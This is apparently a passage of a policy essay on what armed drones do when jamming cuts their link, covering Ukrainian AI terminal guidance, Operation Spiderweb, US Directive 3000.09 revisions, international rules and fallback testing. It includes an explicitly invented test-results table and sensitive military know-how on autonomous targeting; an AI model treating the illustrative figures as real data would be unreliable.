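None of these sources compares similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. The New York Times reports that Bumblebees went to some of Ukraine's best-managed units, which would raise their hit rate, and that crews saved them for important missions, which may be harder. Terminal guidance probably helps a lot where jamming is heavy and the target is easy to see, and the makers' figures are probably closer to a best case than to an average.

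Forces have a good reason to buy autonomy modules even if the makers exaggerate the benefits. CSIS describes The Fourth Law's module, which costs $50 to $100. Adding a $100 module to a $350 drone raises the price by 29%, so the module pays for itself if the hit rate rises from 15% to just over 19%.

According to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine wanted in early 2025 to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million, up from 0.5%. By the end of the year, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules and X-Drone more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, but the New York Times still found human-piloted drones "far more abundant". The technology has spread since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began attacking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026, and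 considers the jamming problem that Jajcay described largely solved.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia. The service's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* gives the account of its head, Vasyl Maliuk. Agents set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, bought five trucks and hired drivers. The trucks carried small wooden cabins containing the drones, with batteries and solar panels to keep them charged. The agents were out of the country by the time the drivers left for the airfields.

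The service's best drone operators flew the attack from a control point. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Maliuk said each operator had a specific aircraft to hit, a model of the terrain and a route. Sources in the service told the Kyiv Post that the operators controlled the drones remotely in real time.

Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* relays the service's statement that drones that lost their signal switched to an autonomous mode, which used AI and preprogrammed flight paths. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the autopilot as ArduPilot, which can continue a programmed mission when the link drops. It also cites reports that planners used old Russian aircraft in museums to train AI to find the bombers' weak spots.

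These accounts are compatible if people flew most of each attack and the software took over when the signal dropped. But the service has not said how many drones lost their signal, or how many of those hit anything. Spiderweb therefore shows which fallback planners chose, but provides very little evidence of how well it worked.

Other details of the operation are uncertain. Maliuk spoke of 150 drones, while Janes cites official Ukrainian statements that give 117. The Security Service of Ukraine wrote on its site that the attack destroyed 41 aircraft, but the statement relayed by Euromaidan Press said that 41 were struck and some could be repaired. Janes adds that the attack on one of the five airbases failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

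Continuing was probably the right fallback for this mission because the alternatives were worse. A drone that returned would have found an abandoned truck. One that landed might have given Russia a working drone, and one that hovered would have been an easy target for the guards until its battery died. The targets also suited autonomous targeting, since a parked bomber is large, looks like little else and is unlikely to move in the few minutes between launch and impact. The people nearby are mostly military personnel. Few targets near the front line have all these advantages.

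### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone avoids the problem by using a thin glass cable instead of radio. The cable unwinds as the drone flies, carrying video to the pilot and commands back. Neither jammers nor hills can block the signal. The pilot can watch the target until impact and steer the drone away if a child appears. No form of terminal guidance allows this once a radio link is lost.

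Both sides turned to these drones when machine vision proved disappointing. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard may not be typical, because the Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine as a whole relies on these drones far less than Russia does.

A fibre-optic drone can fly no farther than the length of its cable, and Jajcay explains that it cannot easily circle a target or double back because it may tangle the line. The pilot can also lose control if the cable catches on an obstacle. The drone therefore still needs a fallback for a lost link, though the enemy can no longer break that link from a distance with a jammer.

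Cost has become a bigger obstacle. According to the Kyiv Independent, the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while an ordinary radio drone can cost as little as $350. If a radio drone hits 10% of the time under jamming, a fibre-optic drone at the old total price of $650 would have been better value with a hit rate above 19%. At the new total of $2,850, it needs a hit rate above 81%. Shorter spools are cheaper, and a radio drone's low price doesn't help if it cannot reach the target at all. Still, the price rise makes a $100 AI module much more attractive, even though fibre gives better human control. Both countries import most of their cable from China, so the supply could also shrink for political reasons.

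### The case for continuing

The first argument is that if drones break off an attack when they lose their link, the enemy can protect any target with a jammer. A Russian unit could protect a rocket launcher firing at a town by parking a jammer beside it. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and cannot easily replace its drones with infantry. CSIS describes taking soldiers out of direct combat as an "existential necessity" for the Ukrainian armed forces.

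This argument is strong, but it depends on how good the alternatives are. Artillery and mortars also work under jamming, and Jajcay cannot remember striking a target beyond mortar range. Most of his team's targets had already been hit by another weapon. Jamming would therefore have weakened his unit less than the hit rates suggest, although long-range drones have no such substitute.

Supporters also argue that a human has already made the decision to attack, and that the drone is like an artillery shell, which nobody can call back either. Terminal guidance may also improve on what pilots did before. Jajcay describes how a pilot who expected to lose the signal near the ground would climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia carried it there. If the alternative to a guided drone is an unguided one with the same explosive, guidance should reduce stray hits.

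The comparison with a shell has a weakness, because the people who fire a shell can check the place it will hit, while a locked drone follows an object and may explode somewhere nobody has checked. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a truck on an empty road. The drone is 250 metres behind, flying at 20 metres per second, and the truck is driving away at 15. The drone gains five metres each second, so it needs 50 seconds to catch up, by which time the truck has gone 750 metres and may be passing a bus stop.

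The last argument is that failed attacks get people killed. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation can cut the number of drones per target from eight or nine to one or two. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes each in good conditions. At that rate, an enemy gun could keep firing for two and a quarter hours during nine attempts in a row, compared with half an hour during two. Each launch also endangers the launch crew by giving the enemy another chance to find it. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a single FPV strike typically involves three to six people.

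### What can change after the link drops

How much can go wrong depends mainly on how long the drone flies without a link. For a stationary target and a drone at 20 metres per second, the figures are:

| Distance at which the link drops | Time until impact | How far a person could walk in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 12.5 seconds | 19 m |
| 400 m | 20 seconds | 30 m |
| 1,000 m | 50 seconds | 75 m |
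| 2,000 m | 100 seconds | 150 m |

Early Underdog modules could guide a drone for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. The longer range lets pilots attack through a much wider belt of jamming, but it also gives civilians five times as long to enter the blast area after lock-on. A pilot can reduce this risk by locking on as late as possible, just outside the jammer's reach. This works against a portable jammer with a radius of 250 metres, but not against the long-range jammers that Russia also uses, which may cut the link long before the pilot can see the target.

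A longer range also weakens the human decision that is supposed to justify the attack. At two kilometres, a tank may be a few blurred pixels on a cheap camera. CSIS gives an average range of one kilometre for automatic target recognition in combat. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, though the two figures may refer to different cameras. If the pilot could not tell what the object was, nobody has properly chosen the target, even though a person pressed the button. Pavlov and Hunder describe Mex's target, 20 kilometres away, only as "what appeared to be a Russian tank".

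The software can also lose a target that the pilot identified correctly. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. No one is known to have been hurt, but the same error beside a road could kill someone. Designers therefore need a fallback for losing the lock as well as the link. If the current image no longer matches the saved one well, the drone could climb away or dive into ground that the pilot had marked as empty. Either fallback would miss some real targets, since smoke or a turn in the road can also spoil the match.

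Surrender is the hardest case. A captured Russian soldier quoted by CSIS saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until the surrender. For such a soldier, a drone may be the only enemy to surrender to. A pilot with a working link can see raised hands and turn the drone away, as NORDA's test pilot turned away from the car. If the link is lost, the drone will continue toward the soldier, because its software follows the soldier's image and cannot recognize the gesture as surrender.

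These risks differ so much between targets that a single rule for all drones makes little sense. Continuing an attack without the link is easiest to justify when the target is a parked bomber or an artillery piece in a field, the pilot had a clear view of it, and the link failed in the last few seconds. It is much harder to justify when the target is a person on foot or a vehicle on a road that civilians use. The probability that such a target is still valid can fall below the strike threshold while the drone is in the air, and no one can notice this without the link.

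### Pressure to move faster in the United States

The US military is reorganising around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

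A team called Project Agincourt has about a year to prepare it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets these dates:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on new powers, including over purchasing |
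| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

According to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers and to deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". To win the cost exchange, its drones should cost less than what they destroy.

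These plans don't require a drone to keep attacking when it loses its link. But a command that judges its drones by cost per target destroyed would tend to favour continuing, unless it also investigates what its jammed drones hit. The loss is easy to count when a drone breaks off an attack and crashes in a field, but if it continues and kills a passer-by, nobody may find out, because without the link there is no video. To investigate, the command would need a second drone to film the attack, as the team at Borysivka had, or a recording that survives the explosion.

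Funding adds to the pressure. According to *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

*Defining Autonomy* makes the best case for hurrying. It argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But its claims about Russia are inconsistent. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia's V2U has come closest, and later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". If the first statement is right, the United States has more time than the second implies.

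Claims about China are even weaker. The New York Times quotes Schmidt, who supports human control but also supplies AI-guided weapons, as saying that "Russia and China do not have this doctrine" of keeping a human in the decision. His remark is about doctrine and does not show what Chinese drones do under jamming.

*Defining Autonomy* proposes a remedy that is more cautious than its argument. It recommends that US forces experiment with autonomy in their own training exercises, where they control the conditions. Before a war, they could jam their own drones and count how often each fallback hits the right target, the wrong one or nothing.

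## What do the rules require when contact is lost?

From 2012, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, said that many armed drones that lost their link could attack only targets that a person had already chosen. The Pentagon removed that rule in 2023, but other provisions now impose most of the same limits. The directive has never required a drone to stop attacking simply because its link has dropped.

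The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to authorise each engagement. If it did, every lost link would end an attack, because the operator would no longer be in the loop. The directive describes how to get approval for autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. People often think the policy is stricter. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy did require a human to authorise each engagement, and replies that he was "simply wrong". In June 2026, a defence official made a similar claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human had "always been in the loop".

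The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. Both versions exclude unarmed vehicles, mines, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by laser or wire. The policy therefore does not cover unarmed drone boats, and it probably does not cover fibre-optic FPV drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

### The sentence that disappeared

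Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both versions of the directive put terminal guidance in this category if a person chose the target. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the American Switchblade 600 can pursue a selected target after losing its data link. Neither version forbids this.

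The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they did not select and engage any target that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone sent to attack a truck could finish that attack without a link, but it could not switch to a tank it detected on the way.

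The sentence was less absolute than it looks, because it set a condition for using the normal approval process. A weapon that did not meet the condition could still go ahead if three of the Pentagon's most senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding. In effect, a drone could not choose new targets after losing its link unless those officials had agreed to it.

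The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the sentence. It lets a semi-autonomous weapon skip the senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explains that any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs a review. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link drops has such a mode, so it would need senior approval under either version.

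Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. His commentary on the new version covers only the changes he considered most significant, and the deleted sentence is not among them. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the revision consisted of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. That is a fair description of how the revision affected drones designed to search for targets on their own, but the change could matter more for other weapons.

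### What changed in practice

The new test depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do. Suppose a drone loses its link while following a truck, and a software fault switches its lock to an ambulance. Nobody intended the drone to choose its own targets, so under this test it has no autonomous mode and needs no senior review. The 2012 wording explicitly required designs to prevent such a switch. The 2023 version covers it only through a general duty to minimise failures, which doesn't specify what the drone should do. The Department of Defense's 2021 safety guide still contains the specific rule but is only advisory.

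The rules for defensive weapons on uncrewed vehicles changed the most. The 2012 directive let supervised autonomous weapons skip the senior review if they defended crewed bases or vehicles and did not target people. Scharre explains that the crew requirement kept people close enough to shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre adds that weapons defending crewed sites must be responding to urgent or mass attacks to qualify, but the new exemption has no such limit.

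These weapons must be "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that an operator can step in and stop them before they do unacceptable damage. On an uncrewed boat, the operator needs a working link to do this. Suppose a drone boat carries a gun that shoots at approaching drones and boats, and an enemy jams its link just as a fishing boat comes near. If the gun keeps working, nobody can stop it, but if it holds fire, the enemy can capture the drone boat. The directive doesn't specify which the designer should choose. Its definition of "operator-supervised" concerns how the weapon was designed, not whether its link is working at that moment, though one could argue that a weapon beyond its operator's reach is no longer supervised and so loses the exemption.

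In another respect, the 2023 version is stricter. The 2012 directive let operators select a "specific target group" without defining one, so a programme office might have argued that every tank of a certain model was a group. The new definition requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and rules out a general type. Scharre calls this the directive's most significant clarification. If US forces fielded weapons like those now flying in Ukraine, the rules would probably apply as follows:

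| What the software does without a link | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the object that the pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Moves a rough mark onto a nearby vehicle | Unclear, because the pilot may have meant another vehicle | Unclear |
| Looks for a type of target across a wide area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Searches for anything worth attacking | Autonomous | Yes |

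The second row is the most worrying, because a programme office could describe the software as an aiming aid and avoid the review.

In both versions, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to ask for the waiver together, but Scharre points out that any one of them can now ask alone.

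Outsiders cannot check how often these rules affect a weapon. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. After the 2023 revision, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. The deleted sentence may therefore never have stopped a weapon. It may also have led designers to drop risky features early to avoid the review, which would leave no public trace.

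### Ending an attack outside its limits

The provision that now matters most after a lost link requires a weapon to complete its attack within a timeframe, a geographic area and any other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

The 2012 directive already contained this provision, so it did not replace the deleted sentence. The 2012 version limited only time, and the 2023 version added the area and the other constraints. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Human Rights Watch criticizes the 2023 directive overall but describes the added limits as a positive development.

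This provision applies when a drone exceeds its limits, not when it loses its link. A drone within its limits may continue the attack even without a link. Once it exceeds them, it can request its operator's permission to continue if it has a link, but must end the attack if it doesn't.

How much this protects people depends on the limits. In the earlier example, a drone flying at 20 metres per second chased a truck that was 250 metres ahead and driving away at 15. The drone needed 50 seconds to catch up, and in that time the truck drove 750 metres. If the commander had set a limit of 500 metres on how far the truck could drive after the pilot approved the attack, the drone would have had to break off after 33 seconds, when it was still about 83 metres behind. With a limit of one kilometre, the attack would have gone ahead, even if the truck was passing a bus stop by then. The directive contains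 no figures, so a commander could set a limit of one street and two minutes, or of a whole district and a day.

The drone also has to detect when it has reached a limit. A clock is enough for a time limit, but an area limit requires the drone to track its position, which jamming may prevent. Suppose a drone loses satellite navigation at the centre of a circle with a radius of two kilometres, and the possible error in its position grows by five metres every second. Even if it steers to stay at the centre, after 6 minutes and 40 seconds it could be outside the circle. A cautious designer would make it end the attack at that point. The directive doesn't require this, though it does require weapons to function as expected against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures.

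A requirement to end the engagement also leaves open what happens to the drone. The drone could comply by flying home, landing or crashing in an empty field.

The 2023 version also requires less certainty from the Pentagon. In 2012, design, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons stayed within their limits. Now they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave under every kind of jamming, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

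### How much failure is acceptable?

Both versions of the directive include jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and both require designers to minimise failures. Designers must therefore still plan for a lost link, even without the deleted sentence.

In 2023, the Pentagon added an explanation of "minimising". Designers must reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to an "acceptable" level while keeping the weapon able to carry out its mission. They do not have to aim for the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

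Suppose 1,000 attack drones lose their links on the way to approved targets. If they all hold fire, they strike no targets, valid or invalid. If they all continue and 5% of the targets are no longer valid, 50 strikes are wrong. Suppose the designers find that 40 of those 50 come from drones with more than 15 seconds left in their attack when the link dropped. If only the drones with more than 15 seconds left break off, ten wrong strikes remain. The directive requires someone to decide whether those ten are acceptable, but it does not require designers to eliminate them by making every drone hold fire.

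The addition does not forbid holding fire as a fallback. A programme office could choose it for a drone that attacks supply trucks, where missing a target matters little. But if a commander needs a weapon that works under jamming, a design that always holds fire would not meet the mission's objectives, and the commander could cite the glossary to argue against it.

Human Rights Watch objects that it may be right for some weapons never to engage, such as those that target people or operate without meaningful human control. This is a reasonable objection to the policy as a whole, because the directive does not ban any type of weapon outright, but a weaker one to the glossary. Every weapon has some risk of hitting the wrong target, so no weapon could comply if "minimise" meant the lowest possible risk.

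The bigger problem is that nobody outside the Pentagon knows what "acceptable" means. The 2023 directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre expects this to help settle how safe a weapon has to be. Publishing a figure for wrong strikes after a lost link would let Congress and allies judge whether the threshold is reasonable, but it might also help an enemy work out how the weapon behaves.

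Human Rights Watch also criticises a change to the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition was a use of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 definition is a use of force "against" them. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition, but it may have narrowed it for fallbacks. If a drone loses its link, crashes as programmed and sets fire to a house, the crash has damaged the house, but it is harder to argue that anyone used force against the house.

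### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI across national security. In early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Vincent's account of the 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command lists that project's deadlines but does not mention an update to the directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it.

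The memorandum requires the new directive to fit a broader policy, under which AI systems must be robust and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

A drone with a working link can be both robust and controllable. Without the link, nobody can monitor or correct the drone, so the only way to keep some control is to build limits into it beforehand. But a drone that breaks off its mission at those limits performs less well outside its intended conditions, so more control means less robustness. The memorandum doesn't rank the two, so whoever writes the new directive must decide which takes priority.

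Another passage in the order favours continuing when contact is lost. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. The order mentions contract clauses as one way to do this, so the passage seems aimed mainly at suppliers. Read literally, though, it would also count against any fallback that an enemy can trigger with a jammer. A new directive should make clear that a weapon may still end an attack when it reaches its limits.

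A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Pentagon head Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might respond by closing bases or airspace to US forces. He added that the prospect of such closures could give an enemy a reason to deliberately cause an incident by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

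This is a serious concern for fallbacks in particular, because an enemy who knows that a US drone continues its attack without a link could jam it as it approaches a target near an allied village, so that nobody can call it off if civilians appear. Gallego asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would balance speed against this kind of manipulation and whether its autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He did not ask what a weapon should do when it loses contact. He requested answers by 26 June and had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after the letter.

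Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the current text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. He also saw an opportunity for Congress to put human decisions about the use of force into law.

### Manual control of a jammed drone

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a law in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it completed on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists its main requirements. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give their controllers enough monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. They would also need "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control".

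The legislative text applies the manual control requirement to systems that are degraded, jammed or spoofed. This makes sense on a warship, where sailors can walk over to the weapon and take control even if every radio is jammed. On a small drone the requirement nearly contradicts itself, because the jamming that makes manual control necessary also prevents it. A second radio on another frequency would help against a weak jammer, and a fibre-optic cable against any jammer. Without either, the requirement would have little effect, because it applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

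A better rule would also cover what the weapon does when manual control is unavailable. The sentence the Pentagon deleted in 2023 did this, and Congress could restore it. Congress could also require supervised weapons on uncrewed vehicles to have a stated fallback for a lost link, which would close the gap the 2023 exemption opened.

The draft's incident repository, which would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may be its most useful part for this purpose. If it recorded whether each weapon had a link at the time, the Pentagon could compare how often different fallbacks went wrong. The records of target selection would also help, but only if they survived the weapon's explosion or reached a ground station before the link dropped.

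The draft's future was uncertain that summer, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, noted that the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight and control of autonomous weapons. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on design and safety requirements, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Small Wars Journal quotes a critic, Tsotniashvili, who considers writing the directive into law necessary but insufficient, because oversight could become "ceremonial". Manual control would be ceremonial in this sense if nobody could contact the drone.

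### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

Britain and NATO rely on broader principles. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook for dependable AI, covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting its limits in advance. A drone that has lost its link could therefore comply if someone chose suitable limits before launch, which is close to the American position.

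NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include "governability", which requires that people be able to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the 2023 directive repeats, contain nearly the same wording. A radio-operated off switch may satisfy this principle on a test range but not under jamming. A drone that has lost contact would have to deactivate itself, and its monitor could detect that it had left a permitted area but usually not that it was attacking the wrong truck.

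The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have produced more specific ideas. The convention is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 2023, the states taking part agreed on a report that included limits on a weapon's targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of operation. That year, the United States and several allies also proposed safeguards that included self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms.

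These ideas have not become binding rules with specific figures. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in favour of a new treaty in 2023, while the United States opposed one and preferred voluntary commitments. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Countries that disagree about a treaty still support limits on time and area, which makes these limits the most promising basis for a common rule on lost contact.

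### Rules with deadlines: naval and land mines

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines is an early precedent for regulating weapons that nobody controls. It requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and a torpedo to become harmless if it misses. These rules protect ships that pass later and have no part in the battle, much as a lost-link rule for drones would protect people on a road.

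The 1996 protocol on land mines, which belongs to the same convention as the UN talks, adds failure rates. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area, it requires two mechanisms. One destroys the mine. The other is a backup that makes the mine inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The limits for a field of 10,000 such mines are:

| Time after laying | Share that may still be dangerous | Number of mines |
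|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% that failed to self-destruct | 1,000 |
| 120 days | 1 in 1,000 that still work as mines | 10 |

These limits determine how reliable the backup must be. If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves and the backup fails in a share q of those, the share still working is 0.1 × q. Keeping this at or below 0.001 requires q to be at most 0.01, so the backup must work in at least 99% of those cases. This assumes that a fault in the self-destruct mechanism doesn't make the backup more likely to fail. A battery is a good fail-safe backup because it runs down without needing anything else to work.

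A comparable rule for attack drones might allow at most one in 100 to still be able to attack ten minutes after an operator's approval, and at most one in 10,000 after a day. The one-day limit matters because a drone's warhead can remain dangerous after its flight battery dies. A drone that lands with a live charge endangers anyone who finds it, unless its fuse also needs power and loses it within hours.

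The protocol's timers start when someone lays the mine, so an enemy cannot start them early. Drone designers could also copy this feature by starting a drone's time limit at launch or at the operator's approval, so that jamming cannot shorten it. If the limit started when the link was lost, an enemy could start the countdown by jamming the link.

The protocol limits how long a mine stays dangerous, but it doesn't make the mine any better at distinguishing a soldier from a child. Likewise, a drone that meets a ten-minute limit can still hit the wrong target in the second minute. The protocol is also much weaker for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need these mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Most countries later decided that time limits were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997.

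Some drones may already be close to meeting the protocol's definition of a mine, which covers munitions placed on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near. A drone that lands beside a road, loses its link and attacks the next vehicle without an operator would behave much like a mine. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so if lawyers classified such a drone as one, the directive's limits on time and area would no longer apply. The protocol would still apply, but with its weaker requirements for weapons aimed at vehicles.

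## How can fallback behaviour be tested?

A time limit or return-home rule protects people only if it works when the radio link drops, but testers see these fallbacks far less often than normal flight. Suppose a drone loses its radio link on one flight in 50 and, independently, its satellite navigation on one flight in 50. It would lose both on one flight in 2,500, so a few hundred test flights would probably not reveal how it responds. In war, a jammer can cause both losses on every flight.

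Testers therefore have to cause the failures themselves, which is expensive. Jamming satellite navigation can affect airliners and phones far beyond a test range, so testers need permission and a remote site. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that simulating failures may require special test environments, and that systems can fail in so many ways that mapping them all is hard. A failed test can also endanger the people running it, as happened in the US Navy's 2025 boat trials.

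### Counting the combinations

The small armed drone in the earlier example depends on six inputs: its radio link, satellite navigation, camera, compass, barometer and motion sensors. If each can be normal, degraded or lost, the drone can be in 3⁶ = 729 states. It can move from any state to any of the other 728, so there are 729 × 728 = 530,712 possible changes. At 20 minutes per flight, testing each state once would take 243 hours, and testing each change once would take about 20 years of flying day and night.

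Testers usually start with single faults and pairs of faults, which make up only a tenth of the states:

| Inputs degraded or lost | Number of states |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 12 |
| Two | 60 |
| Three | 160 |
| Four | 240 |
| Five | 192 |
| Six | 64 |

Combinatorial testing covers the pairs with fewer flights. Six inputs form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of conditions, which makes 135 combinations. Each flight sets all six inputs and so covers 15 combinations, and 12 well-chosen flights are enough to cover all 135. However, most of these flights have several faults at once, so it can be hard to tell which fault caused a failure.

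Those 12 flights would miss most combinations of three. There are 540, and each flight covers 20, so 12 flights cover at most 240. Suppose the drone flies home by satellite navigation when it loses its link. If it has no satellite position either, it lands where it is, using its camera to avoid people. Testing any two of these failures together would reveal no problem, because the drone could still fly home by satellite, land using its camera, or follow the operator's order to climb and head home by compass. The problem appears only when all three fail and the drone lands without a working camera to help it avoid people.

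Testing every state would not test the transitions between states. A test that began with the link already cut would not have found the Fire Scout's apparent fault, in which a command just before the link was lost cancelled the return. Testers also have to restore each input after cutting it, because some drones that cope well with losing a signal cope badly when it comes back.

### Injecting faults into the example drone

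Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording what the system does. For the example drone, with a dummy warhead, the procedure might be:

1. Fly the mission with nothing wrong, as a baseline.
2. Cut the link. Do this before the operator approves a target, just after approval, and a few seconds before impact, because the right fallback may differ.
3. Corrupt the navigation by adding an error to the reported position that grows by one metre every second.
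4. Blur the camera by passing its images through a filter before they reach the classifier.
5. Cut the link and corrupt the navigation together.
6. Restore each input and check when the drone leaves its fallback.

Each time, the testers record how long the drone took to detect the fault, which mode it entered and how the flight ended. They should write down the correct response beforehand, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the drone does. With invented results, the record could look like this:

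| Fault | Detection time | Mode entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link cut | 5 seconds | Return | Landed at base |
| Position drifts | 60 seconds, by the operator | Manual control | Operator flew it home by video |
| Camera blurred | 2 seconds | Weapon locked | No attack |
| Link cut and position drifts | 5 seconds for the link, never for the drift | Return | Landed 500 metres from base |

The drone passed all three single-fault tests, but only because the operator noticed the drift on the video. When the link was cut, nobody could see the drift. The drone flew ten kilometres home at 20 metres per second, and over those 500 seconds the error grew by 500 metres.

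Test results also depend on where testers inject the fault. The drone described on the ArduPilot forum, which generated its own heartbeats, would have passed a test that simulated a lost link by deleting every heartbeat inside the autopilot. Switching off the real transmitter would have exposed the fault. Software injection is cheaper and easier to repeat, but testers need some flights with real radios and jamming to check its results.

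The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends a test interface that lets testers change sensor readings, inject software faults and override the controls. It also recommends runtime assurance during tests. The testers' stop command needs a separate link, because otherwise a test that jams the drone would also block that command.

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* injected faults into simulated flights and reported an average detection rate of 94%, but only 68% for a weak motor. An average can therefore hide the fault that most needs attention. Even a drone that detects every fault can choose the wrong fallback.

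### How many clean trials are enough?

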